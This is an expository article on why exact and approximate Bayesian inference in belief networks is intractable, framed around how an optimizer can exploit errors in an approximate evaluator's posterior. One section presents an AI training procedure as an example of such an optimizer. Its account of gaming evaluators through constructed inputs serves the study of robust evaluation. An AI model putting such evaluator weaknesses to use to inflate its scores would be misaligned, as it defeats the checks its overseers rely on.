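# Intractable Bayesian inference and the exploitability of approximate posteriors

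## Bayesian evaluators and the errors of computed beliefs

Bayesian inference is a method for revising beliefs using evidence. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world before any observation, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each possible observation in each state. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the probability of each state given the observation. Spam filters and medical diagnosis systems use versions of this method.

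To make a decision, a Bayesian evaluator uses the posterior to score each option by its expected value, the average of the option's possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. (Some evaluators instead score an option by its probability of causing harm, and most of what follows applies to them too.) For rich models, nobody knows a general way to compute the posterior exactly in reasonable time, so working evaluators approximate it. The accuracy of the approximation for each option matters a great deal once some process is searching for options that score well.

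### One alarm, one decision

Suppose that 1% of machines of some type have a hidden fault. Each machine carries an alarm, which sounds in 90% of faulty machines and, falsely, in 5% of sound ones. The alarm on one machine goes off. Among 10,000 such machines, 100 have the fault and 90 of those set off their alarms; of the 9,900 without it, 495 set off theirs. So 90 of the 585 alarms are genuine, or about 15.4%. Bayes' rule is the same calculation in symbols:

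P(fault | alarm) = P(alarm | fault) × P(fault) / P(alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) / 0.0585 ≈ 0.154

The 1% is the prior, the 90% and 5% give the likelihood, the sounding alarm is the evidence, and 15.4% is the exact posterior. Most people guess a much higher number because they focus on the 90% and forget how rare faults are.

An operator can run the machine at full load, which gains 10 if there is no fault and loses 100 if there is one. The expected value is 0.846 × 10 − 0.154 × 100, or about −6.9, so an evaluator with the exact posterior rejects the option.

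Two variables hardly need a diagram, but larger models do, and the usual one is a belief network, also known as a Bayesian network. Pearl, in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, defined it as a directed graph without cycles. Its nodes stand for propositions or variables, its arcs mark direct dependencies, and conditional probabilities set the strength of each dependency. The alarm model has two nodes and one arc, from fault to alarm. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, gives the general rule, in which the probability of any complete state of the network is a product with one factor per node:

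P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

This makes the description compact. A network of 100 yes-or-no variables, each with at most three parents, needs no more than 800 numbers, while a list of the probabilities of all its states would need about 10³⁰. But computing with the network can still take a long time. To answer a question such as "how probable is a fault, given these readings?", the direct method adds up the probabilities of every state that fits the evidence, and with 100 unobserved variables there are about 10³⁰ such states. Some algorithms avoid most of these additions on some networks, but no known algorithm does so on all networks.

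### The inference gap

An evaluator that cannot compute the whole sum will use a shortcut. Suppose the shortcut returns a posterior of 5% for the fault instead of 15.4%. The full-load option now scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5, and the evaluator accepts it. The error comes entirely from the computation, since the model and the evidence were both correct.

The inference gap of an option is its score under the approximate posterior minus its score under the exact one, here 4.5 − (−6.9), or about 11.4. With two states it has a simple form. If p is the exact probability of a fault and q the approximate one, then

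gap = (p − q) × (payoff without a fault − payoff with a fault)

which for the alarm is 0.104 × 110. The gap therefore belongs to an option as much as to a posterior. An option that pays 3 whatever happens has no gap at all, however bad the approximation. Multiply the stakes of the full-load option by ten and the gap grows to 114, with the approximation no worse than before. Nor does every gap change a decision. The option breaks even at a fault probability of one in eleven, about 9.1%, so an evaluator that computed 12% would overrate the option by 3.7 and still refuse it.

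When there are many possible states, the gap is the sum over states of the error in each state's probability times the payoff there. It is at most the total variation distance between the two posteriors (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event) times the range of the payoffs. This bound guarantees a small gap only if the range is modest. If the payoffs have a range of a million, a posterior with a total variation error of only 0.001 can still produce a gap of 1,000.

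Standard decision theory assumes the exact posterior, which *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) notes is sufficient for making optimal decisions. One can therefore compute beliefs first and consider the payoffs afterwards, but this separation is no longer optimal with an approximate posterior. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani had already argued this in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, and proposed fitting the approximation to the decision at hand so that it is most accurate where errors would lead to the largest losses. This helps when the losses are known beforehand, but less so when someone else can propose a new option with different stakes after the approximation has been fitted.

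### Data, model and computation

Evaluators go wrong for reasons other than computation, and it is easy to blame one for another.

One reason is too little data. After one alarm, the posterior probability of a fault is 15.4%. If a second alarm of the same kind, with its own independent sensor, also sounds, the probability rises to about 77%, and if it stays silent, the probability drops to about 1.9%. An evaluator that refuses the full-load option after one alarm may be refusing a good machine, but it has made no mistake, and the solution is to collect more readings.

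Misspecification is an error in the model or the prior. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 9% on humid days and 1% on dry ones, half the days are humid, and the model allows only one rate. As records accumulate over the years, the evaluator will become more certain that this rate is 5%. Exact inference will then return 15.4% after every alarm, when the right figure is about 9% on a humid day and 48% on a dry one. The review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) makes the general point that the influence of the prior fades as the sample grows, whereas more data generally cannot reduce the effect of a wrong model. More data may even make the evaluator more confident in a wrong estimate.

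The third source of error, and the subject here, is computation. Computational error can occur even with a perfect model and unlimited data. It can also occur when the model is misspecified. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) points out that a wrong model still has an exact posterior, which an algorithm can still miss. The two errors may even offset each other. On a humid day, an approximate posterior of 9% would be nearer the truth than the exact 15.4%, but it would still have an inference gap, because the gap compares two calculations from the same model and doesn't measure how good the model is.

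In practice, people trade errors in the model against errors in computing the posterior. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a thesis that divides approximations into those made in setting up the problem and those made in computing the posterior, warns that the two interact. A designer can always choose a model simple enough to solve exactly, but this introduces misspecification. The thesis concentrates on computation partly because a very flexible model probably loses little by failing to express the true process. That is a fair reason to worry about computation as models grow more flexible, although the claim is only likely to hold, not guaranteed.

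Exact inference would not fix misspecification, so even a perfect computer would not make a Bayesian evaluator safe to optimize against, as the essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimize for it. Some writers had hoped that an evaluator could escape this by spreading its belief over many candidate goals instead of trusting one. The essay replies that a weighted average of imperfect goals is itself imperfect. It adds that Bayesian guarantees usually need realizability, the assumption that at least one hypothesis under consideration is true, which is hard to justify for a system much smaller than the world it models. Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal the essay criticizes, holds that an evaluator that properly accounted for all its uncertainty would have no Goodhart problem left, but even then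 the accounting would have to be computed.

### What an optimizer adds

An optimizer here is any process that searches for options the evaluator scores highly. Examples include a fraudster, a training procedure that adjusts an AI system's outputs toward higher scores, and a purchasing department going through a thousand bids. Only the fraudster intends to deceive, but all three determine which inputs the evaluator's verdict depends on.

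That makes the usual measure of accuracy misleading. For example, an evaluator might assess 1,000 machines whose alarms have sounded, where full load is worth −6.9 on each. It computes the posterior correctly for 999 and returns 5% for the last. It is then 99.9% accurate, with an average gap of about a hundredth of a point. But it refuses full load on those 999 and accepts it on the last, so the only option it accepts is a mistake. The 99.9% figure is correct for a machine drawn at random, but this machine was selected because the evaluator got its posterior wrong.

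An average-case guarantee promises accuracy on average over a stated distribution of inputs, while a worst-case guarantee covers every input. Test results are at best evidence for an average-case guarantee. There is also reason to expect errors to cluster on unusual inputs. In amortized inference, for example, engineers train a neural network once to map any observation directly to a posterior. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* explains that the errors can be large on observations unlike those the probabilistic model typically generates, because training has not yet made the network accurate there. In its experiments, the approximate posterior moved further from the correct one as the observations became less typical, and a search for high scores need not stay among typical observations.

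Optimizers differ in how much information they have about the evaluator's errors. In blind selection, the options come from a source that has no information about these errors, and the optimizer keeps the option with the highest score. Some errors inflate scores, and the more options there are, the more likely it is that the top option won because of such an error. In deliberate construction, the optimizer builds an input around a known weakness.

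The alarm example also illustrates construction. Suppose the first alarm sounds and a second, independent one stays silent, so the exact probability of a fault is 1.9%. An option that pays 10 without a fault and loses 1,000 with one is then worth about −9.0. An optimizer now adds a third display that merely repeats the second alarm. The belief network includes the arc between them, so exact inference gives the copy no weight. But if the evaluator's algorithm saves time by treating all alarms as independent, it counts the silence twice, computes a fault probability of 0.2%, and values the option at about +8.0. The optimizer produces this error in one attempt, without relying on luck.

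*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* similarly distinguishes regressional Goodhart, the predictable disappointment from choosing by an imperfect estimate, from adversarial Goodhart, which involves an opponent. For the regressional kind, the essay suggests calibration, which means that experience could not systematically correct the estimates up or down. Against an opponent, it says evaluators will probably need to randomize their choices, as players do in many games. Calibration would do little to protect against the copied alarm, since an evaluator can have an excellent record on ordinary machines without ever having encountered a duplicate display.

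### Terms from complexity theory

How much of the gap better algorithms could close is a question for complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work they require grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on an input of size n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. Huggins measures the size of a belief network by the total size of its probability tables.

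NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku, which is slow to solve but quick to check. In the standard NP problem, satisfiability (SAT), a computer is given a formula that joins yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not", and must decide whether some setting of the variables makes the formula true.

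A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer, so that a fast algorithm for the second would also solve the first. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and SAT is NP-hard.

The class #P (read "sharp P") consists of problems that involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. Counting is closely related to probability. If fair coin flips set the variables of a formula, the probability that the formula is true is the number of solutions divided by the number of possible settings.

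BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can answer correctly with probability at least two thirds on every input. Repeated runs can make the chance of error as small as one likes. RP is stricter because the algorithm must never answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and must answer "yes" at least half the time when the correct answer is "yes".

Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves SAT, or equivalently that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, differs from NP. Nobody has proved this, and hardness results for inference depend on assumptions of this kind. Two results from late 2026 are closely related to the question but don't settle it. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow SAT must be. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential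 Time Refutation* (2026) describes the new algorithm, whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential but much faster than any polynomial. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. In November, a proof appeared that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), it remains unknown whether a computer can solve #P problems in polynomial time.

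This kind of hardness concerns worst-case inputs, which may be rare. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P could differ from NP while SAT solvers and neural networks continue to work well on the problems people care about. An evaluator under optimization pressure can rely less on hard inputs being rare, because the optimizer influences which inputs it receives. The central question is whether any algorithm fast enough to use can compute beliefs that remain reliable while an optimizer searches for errors in them.

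## Why exact inference in belief networks is intractable

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard. His proof, a reduction from SAT, translates any logical formula into a belief network in which one probability shows whether the formula has a solution. An algorithm that computed every such probability in polynomial time would therefore make P equal to NP.

### From a formula to a network

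Take the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not-x₁ or x₃). It has three variables and two clauses, the parts in brackets. The translation goes as follows:

1. Each variable becomes a node with no parents that is true with probability 1/2, like a fair coin.
2. Each clause becomes a node whose parents are the variables in it. Its table holds only zeros and ones, so the node is true if the clause holds and false if it doesn't.
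3. A final node, Y, is true exactly when all the clause nodes are true.

All the randomness comes from the coins. With n variables there are 2ⁿ ways for the coins to land, each with probability 1/2ⁿ, and Y is true for the ones that satisfy the formula. So

P(Y = true) = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2ⁿ

In the example, if x₁ is false, then (not-x₁ or x₃) holds whatever the value of x₃, but x₂ must be true to satisfy (x₁ or x₂). This gives two solutions. If x₁ is true, x₃ must be true and x₂ can be either value, which gives two more. In total, 4 of the 8 assignments satisfy the formula, so P(Y = true) = 1/2.

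Both clauses depend on x₁, so multiplying their separate probabilities of 3/4 to get 9/16 gives the wrong probability that both hold. This is the same mistake as counting the copied alarm twice, and avoiding it in a large network means keeping track of everything the clauses share.

If Y in step 3 had 50 clause nodes as parents, its table would need 2⁵⁰ rows, and writing it down would take time exponential in the number of clauses. A chain of "and" nodes avoids this, because each node combines just one more clause with the result so far. Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, use a variant in which every "and", "or" and "not" has its own node, so no node needs more than two parents.

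### Counting solutions

Cooper's proof uses only whether P(Y = true) is above zero, but the exact probability also gives the number of solutions, and counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. For example, (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) contains no "not", so setting every variable to true satisfies it. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting the solutions is intractable even for formulas of this kind, and showed that inference in belief networks reduces to such counting problems. Computing a probability in a belief network is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in #P. People believe #P is much harder than NP because, as Huggins explains, a polynomial-time algorithm that could get #P answers in one step would solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of classes that includes NP.

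An evaluator may only need to decide whether to take an option, without computing the exact probability. Suppose the option gains 1 if Y is true and loses 1 if Y is false. Its expected value is positive exactly when more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula. Deciding whether they do is the standard problem for the complexity class PP, and deciding whether a probability in a belief network exceeds a given threshold is PP-complete.

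*Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2011) shows that PP contains NP by adding a new variable z to any formula and considering "the formula or z". Every assignment that sets z to true satisfies this new formula, and those are exactly half of all assignments. A single solution to the original formula, with z set to false, is enough to make a majority.

Sampling does not help with margins this thin. With 20 variables, a majority of one assignment is a margin of about one in a million. Detecting it would take roughly a trillion random samples, but there are only about a million assignments to list, so one might as well use brute force, as Kwisthout remarks. A wrong decision at such a margin also does little harm unless the stakes are enormous. The threshold result would matter little if evaluators could get close to the right probability, but guaranteeing that is also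 intractable, as the next section explains.

### Most probable explanations

An evaluator could try to avoid the sum by finding the most probable state of all the unobserved variables, called the most probable explanation (MPE), and scoring options as if that state were true. Computing the probability of one complete state is easy, since it is a product with one factor per node. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of unobserved variables, and Shimony proved in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) that finding the most probable one is NP-hard. Kwisthout adds that the problem stays hard when every variable is yes-or-no and no node has more than two parents or two children.

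The MPE can also be misleading. Suppose that, given the evidence, a machine is sound with probability 0.4 and has one of three different faults with probability 0.2 each. The most probable explanation is that the machine is sound, although it has a 0.6 probability of being faulty. An evaluator that relied on the MPE would value full load at +10, when its exact value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −56.

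An evaluator who asks only whether there is a fault has to add up the probabilities of the three faults. The general problem of finding the most probable state of some variables while summing over the others is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) problem. It requires a search over candidate states and a sum for each one. Park and Darwiche proved that MAP is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that an NP-style search could solve if it could get the answer to any PP question in one step. MAP remains NP^PP-complete even when there is no evidence and every probability in the network is very close to 1/2. It is also hard on polytrees, networks with at most one path between any two nodes, although computing a probability there takes only linear time. *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks* (2010) shows that even approximating MAP is hard on simple trees if the number of states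 per variable is unbounded.

The optimizer's task is closely related to MAP. Each option is a combination of settings for some of the variables, and the problem is to decide whether any option makes success more probable than a given threshold. Kwisthout lists this problem as also NP^PP-complete. If the evaluator scores options with a polynomial-time approximation instead of the exact posterior, the optimizer's problem drops to NP. In this sense, an approximate evaluator is easier to search against than an exact one.

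### Variable elimination and treewidth

Exact inference is nevertheless fast on many networks. The basic method is variable elimination, which Park and Darwiche describe roughly as follows. The algorithm starts with all the tables in the network, together with the evidence, and chooses an order for the variables. For each variable in turn, it multiplies all the tables that mention the variable into one table, sums the entries over the variable's values, and replaces the original tables with the result. Once all the variables are gone, the product of the remaining numbers is the probability of the evidence.

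In the example formula, let the evidence be that Y is true. Both clauses must then hold, which leaves only the three coins to sum over:

- Eliminate x₂, which appears only in (x₁ or x₂). This clause holds with probability 1 if x₁ is true and 1/2 if x₁ is false.
- Eliminate x₃, which appears only in (not-x₁ or x₃). This clause holds with probability 1/2 if x₁ is true and 1 if x₁ is false.
- Eliminate x₁. The result is 1/2 × (1 × 1/2) + 1/2 × (1/2 × 1) = 1/2.

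No table here has more than four entries. Starting with x₁ would have merged both clauses into a table over all three variables, with eight entries. The difference is trivial in this case, but in a large network a bad order can make the calculation impossible.

The width of an order is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries in its largest table, minus one. The treewidth of a network is the smallest width that any order achieves. Running time grows linearly with the number of variables but exponentially with the width. A chain of a million yes-or-no variables, each depending on the one before, has treewidth 1 and never needs a table with more than four entries. At treewidth 30, the largest table has 2³¹ entries, or about 2.1 billion, which take 17 gigabytes at eight bytes each. At treewidth 50, it takes about 18 million gigabytes.

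Treewidth tends to be low when the variables form small clusters with few links between them, and high when links run throughout the network. Restrictions other than low treewidth help less. Kwisthout and de Campos, in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, note that the threshold problem is still PP-complete without evidence, or with a fixed limit on the number of states per variable. Engineers often try to give each variable few parents. This keeps the original tables small, but it is not enough by itself to make inference tractable, because the networks that encode formulas need no more than two parents per node.

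MAP requires even wider tables, because the algorithm has to finish summing before it starts maximizing, which rules out many good elimination orders. Park and Darwiche generated 100 random networks with 100 variables each. For ordinary inference, they found orders with widths from 11 to 18. When MAP had to find the most likely values of 25 of the variables, the widths rose to between 22 and 34, which made the problems anywhere from difficult to well beyond the computers of the time.

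### Whether large treewidth is always expensive

In 2010 Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that no algorithm can perform exact inference efficiently on arbitrary networks of large treewidth if the exponential-time hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is that solving SAT with three variables per clause takes at least cⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant greater than 1.

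Their proof starts from constraint satisfaction, the problem of giving values to variables so that certain pairs of values are compatible. As in Cooper's reduction, each variable becomes a node with equally likely values, each constraint becomes a true-or-false node, and "and" nodes join the constraints together. The hard part is to do this without inflating the treewidth, since even a neat binary tree of "and" nodes can make it explode. Kwisthout and colleagues arranged the "and" nodes to follow the structure of the original problem, which adds at most three to the treewidth. A lower bound that Marx had proved for constraint satisfaction then carries over to inference. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm for arbitrary networks can run in time

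f(G) × s^o(t / log t)

where G is the network's graph with its arrows removed and the parents of each node linked, s is the network's size, t is the treewidth, f is any computable function, and o(t / log t) stands for anything that grows more slowly than t / log t. In other words, the running time must be exponential in the treewidth, give or take a logarithmic factor in the exponent.

OpenAI's SAT algorithm of October 2026, described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, so the theorem no longer gives a lower bound on the running time of inference.

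Losing that bound does not make inference fast. The theorem shows that fast inference would refute the hypothesis, but it does not establish the converse. The hypothesis was also about deciding whether a formula has a solution, whereas exact inference has to count solutions. Cooper's result does not depend on the hypothesis, and it shows that exact inference is intractable as long as P ≠ NP. Kwisthout and colleagues had pointed out that the hypothesis was a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and that a SAT algorithm faster than exponential but slower than polynomial would refute it without refuting P ≠ NP. Their translation from constraint satisfaction does not use the hypothesis either, so a treewidth-based lower bound for constraint satisfaction under a weaker assumption would also apply to belief networks.

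Results in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) also suggest, given another conjecture, that deterministic algorithms for exact inference need memory exponential in the treewidth. The paper notes that treewidth has remained a determining factor in the resources exact algorithms need since Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter showed its role in 1988. The standard algorithms therefore need a lot of computation when treewidth is large, but the 2010 proof that no algorithm can avoid this relied on the exponential-time hypothesis.

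### Continuous observations

Exact inference in a network with finitely many states may be slow, but it is always possible in principle, whereas with continuous quantities it can be impossible. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, constructed pairs of random quantities that a computer can sample to any accuracy, even though no program can compute the distribution of one given the other.

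One of their constructions starts with a numbered list of all computer programs. It picks a program N at random, with lower numbers more likely, and then generates a number X between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time. The digits are fair coin flips, except that if program N halts at step k, digit k is 1 with probability 1/3. Sampling X is straightforward because a computer only has to run program N for k steps to generate digit k.

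Suppose someone observes X and wants to infer which program was N. A program that never halts makes all values of X equally likely, with density 1. A program that halts at step k gives density 4/3 to values where digit k is 0 and 2/3 to values where it is 1. After correcting for the priors, the ratio of any program's posterior probability to that of a program known to loop forever is 1 if the first program never halts, and 4/3 or 2/3 if it does. Anyone who could compute the posterior could therefore tell whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Ackerman and colleagues also give a smooth version of the construction, so the result does not depend on sudden jumps in the probabilities.

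They found several conditions under which the posterior becomes computable again:

- The observation takes discrete values, each with positive probability.
- The observation has a bounded, computable density given the unknowns, so that Bayes' rule applies directly.
- The measurement includes independent noise that has a bounded, computable density.

Many models in science and engineering meet at least one of these conditions, and digital sensors report only finitely many digits. The result matters more for probabilistic programming languages, in which a user describes a random process as a program and leaves the inference to the system. No such system can handle every model its users can write. Adding a little artificial noise to a difficult model does not solve the problem in general, because no program can compute how small the noise must be to keep the error below a chosen bound.

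A computable posterior can still be slow to compute. One of the proofs of computability for discrete observations uses rejection sampling, which simulates the model repeatedly until a run reproduces the observation. If the observation has a probability of one in a trillion, this takes a trillion runs on average.

### Worst cases and ordinary networks

The hardness results for belief networks concern the worst case over all networks. Inference is NP-hard because some networks encode hard formulas, but a hospital's diagnostic network may be nothing like them. Dagum and Horvitz (2013), in *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning*, argue that worst-case intractability does not invalidate research on faster inference. Their method looks for the variables that make inference most difficult, solves an easier problem for each combination of their values, and takes a weighted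 sum of the answers.

Hard cases may still be common, since a worst-case theorem doesn't show that they are rare. Ackerman and colleagues point to work on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Suppose a network applies such a function to fair coin flips, and we observe the output. If one-way functions exist, as most cryptography assumes, then even sampling the coin flips from their posterior is hard for typical outputs.

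Engineers seldom have a reason to build a network like that. Before running inference on a network they have built, they can use quick heuristics to find an elimination order and its width. In Park and Darwiche's random networks, a width of 18 meant a largest table of about 524,000 entries, which an ordinary laptop can handle easily.

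## Why approximate inference is intractable too

When a network is too densely connected for exact inference, one option is to approximate the answer. Chavez and Cooper (1990), in *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks*, wrote that the hardness of exact inference had already shifted attention to simulation, heuristics and average-case analysis. Their own algorithm estimated posteriors by random simulation, and unlike with earlier algorithms, users could calculate its running time in advance. But it was not fast on every network. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating a posterior in a belief network is NP-hard, even when very large errors are allowed, so no such algorithm is likely to be fast on every network.

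### Absolute and relative error

Let p be the exact probability and q the estimate. An absolute error of at most ε means that q lies between p − ε and p + ε. A relative error of at most ε means that q lies between p / (1 + ε) and p × (1 + ε). In the alarm example, where p is 15.4%, an absolute error of at most 0.05 allows estimates from 10.4% to 20.4%, while a relative error of at most 0.05 allows only 14.7% to 16.2%.

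Relative error is a stricter standard than absolute error. Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that an algorithm that achieves a given relative error also achieves the same absolute error, because probabilities never exceed 1, but that the converse can fail when the probability is very small. The difference matters to an evaluator when a rare outcome carries high stakes. Suppose an option gains 10 but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a million, so it is worth about −90. With an absolute error of 0.01, the evaluator could put the chance of loss at zero and score the option at +10. With a relative error of 0.1, it could not score the option above about −80.

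Relative error is hard to bound even without evidence. In Cooper's network, P(Y = true) is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. An estimate with a relative-error guarantee is zero if and only if the true probability is zero, so any algorithm with such a guarantee, however loose, would solve SAT.

Roth showed that approximating the number of solutions is intractable even for several restricted kinds of formula for which a computer can find a solution quickly. The difficulty therefore goes beyond telling whether a formula has any solutions.

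Estimating how many solutions a formula has can be hard even when finding one is easy. If every clause has the form (a or b), setting all the variables to true satisfies the formula, but finding a solution with as many false variables as possible is NP-hard. Suppose such a formula has 50 variables. We replace each variable with 100 copies, and each clause (a or b) with 10,000 clauses that pair every copy of a with every copy of b. If any copy of a is false, all the copies of b must be true. A variable that was false in the original solution can therefore have any pattern of values across its copies except all true, which gives about 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, while a variable that was true has only one. If a solution to the original formula can have at most m false variables, the new formula has between about 2¹⁰⁰ᵐ and 2¹⁰⁰ᵐ⁺⁵⁰ solutions. The ranges for different values of m are so far apart that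 an estimate of the number of solutions would reveal m even if it were wrong by a factor of a million.

### Dagum and Luby's proof

Dagum and Luby proved that once there is evidence, guaranteeing any fixed absolute error below 1/2 is NP-hard. An error of at most 1/2 is trivial to guarantee, because an algorithm can always answer 1/2 without reading the network.

Suppose some algorithm A could estimate every conditional probability with an absolute error below 1/2. The following procedure would then solve SAT:

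1. Build Cooper's network for the formula and use A to estimate P(x₁ = true | Y = true), the fraction of solutions in which x₁ is true.
2. If the estimate is above 1/2, fix x₁ as true. Otherwise fix it as false.
3. Substitute this value into the formula, build the network for what remains, and do the same for x₂, then x₃, and so on.
4. When every variable has a value, check whether the assignment satisfies the original formula.

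Because the error is below 1/2, an estimate above 1/2 means the exact probability is above 0, so at least one solution has x₁ true. If the estimate is 1/2 or less, the exact probability is below 1, so at least one solution has x₁ false. At least one solution therefore survives every step, and the only assignment left after n steps is a solution. If the formula has no solution, Y = true is impossible and A's estimates are meaningless, but the check in step 4 detects this.

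Suppose A's estimates can be off by up to 0.49 on the earlier formula, (x₁ or x₂) and (not-x₁ or x₃). Half of the solutions have x₁ true, so A may return anything from 0.01 to 0.99. If it returns 0.8, x₁ is fixed as true. The remaining solutions need x₃ to be true and leave x₂ free, so A may return anything in the same range for x₂. If it returns 0.3, x₂ is fixed as false. The exact probability that x₃ is true is now 1, so A must return at least 0.51, and x₃ is fixed as true. The result, true-false-true, satisfies both clauses, even though A's estimates were off by 0.3 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂.

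For deterministic algorithms, this means that polynomial-time approximation is possible only if P = NP. With a randomized algorithm, one can take the median of several runs to make a bad estimate as unlikely as one wants, and so keep the total chance of a mistake over all n steps below one half. The final check ensures that the procedure never reports a solution that doesn't exist, so it would be an RP algorithm for SAT. As Huggins explains, a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that approximates posteriors with high probability is therefore impossible unless RP contains all of NP, which there is good reason to doubt. Kwisthout adds that the proof uses only one evidence node and at most three parents per node, so keeping the network sparse or the observations few is not enough to avoid the problem.

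The argument also shows how large the errors must be. If P ≠ NP, then for every polynomial-time algorithm A, the procedure must fail on some satisfiable formula. At the step where it fails, it sets a variable to a value that no remaining solution has. The evidence rules this value out, yet A gives it a probability of at least 1/2. An option that gains 10 if the variable has that value and loses 5 otherwise is worth −5, but an evaluator using A would score it at +2.5 or more. The theorem guarantees that such a network exists for every polynomial-time algorithm, but it does not identify one that an optimizer could use.

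### Rare evidence

Without evidence, absolute error is easy to control by forward sampling, a method that Kwisthout traces to Henrion. Each run goes through the network from parents to children and draws a value for each variable from its table. The fraction of runs in which an event occurs is the estimate of its probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, the estimate is within ε of the exact value with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of runs is at least

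N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of 0.01 with 95% confidence requires about 18,400 runs. The formula does not include the number of variables, so that many runs is enough for a network of ten variables or ten million. Kwisthout also showed that if no node has many parents, a deterministic algorithm can achieve any fixed absolute error in polynomial time.

This doesn't contradict the hardness of exact inference. If a formula with 100 variables has a single solution, then P(Y = true) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and forward sampling will almost certainly return zero. That estimate has an absolute error of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but it doesn't help decide whether the formula has a solution.

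Tiny probabilities matter once there is evidence, because rejection sampling keeps only the runs that match the observations. This works well when the evidence is fairly common. For example, an alarm sounds on 5.85% of machines, so getting 18,400 usable runs takes about 315,000 in total. But if the evidence is thirty yes-or-no readings, each of which had an even chance of coming out as it did given the ones before it, their joint probability is 2⁻³⁰. Only about one run in a billion matches, so getting 18,400 usable runs would take about 20 trillion.

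Many readings can make evidence rare, but a single observation can be rare too. In Dagum and Luby's proof, the only observation is Y = true, and its probability can be as low as 2⁻ⁿ for a formula with n variables. The posterior is one tiny probability divided by another, so an absolute error that would be negligible in either can completely change the ratio.

A more economical method, likelihood weighting, fixes the evidence nodes at their observed values, draws the other variables as before, and weights each run by how probable it makes the evidence. It wastes fewer runs when many states could explain the evidence moderately well. In Cooper's network it does not help, because a run that fails to satisfy the formula gets a weight of zero. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that both forward sampling with rejection and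 likelihood weighting take exponential time when the observations are rare. They give the number of runs needed to estimate a probability φ with relative error ε as

N = 4 ln(2/δ) / (φε²)

With φ = 2⁻³⁰, a relative error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is about 1.6 trillion samples. The formula also requires φ, the number the simulation is supposed to find. Users can substitute a lower bound on φ, but Dagum and Chavez warn that easily computed bounds may inflate N by a factor as large as 2ⁿ. Even deciding whether N is finite is NP-hard, since it amounts to deciding whether φ is above zero. An evaluator therefore has no general way to work out in advance how many samples would be enough.

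### Networks without extreme probabilities

Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, found a large class of networks on which approximation is provably fast. Across all settings of a node's parents, each value of the node has a highest and a lowest probability in the node's table. The local variance bound, B, is the largest ratio of highest to lowest anywhere in the network. In the alarm model, a fault raises the probability of the alarm from 0.05 to 0.90, a ratio of 18, and lowers the probability of silence from 0.95 to 0.10, a ratio of 9.5, so B for the alarm node is 18.

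Their randomized algorithm guarantees a small relative error in polynomial time if B grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network (Huggins) and the number of evidence nodes has a fixed limit (Kwisthout). Kwisthout adds that B need only cover the evidence nodes and the variables being queried, so the rest of the network can have tables with extreme probabilities.

The algorithm is a variant of likelihood weighting, which helps explain both conditions. The weights of two runs can differ by a factor of at most B with one evidence node and at most Bᵏ with k. If B = 18, the limit is 18 for one alarm and almost 1.9 million for five. When the weights are similar, every run contributes to the estimate, so a modest number of runs is enough. But when they are very different, a few rare runs may have nearly all the weight, and the sample may miss them.

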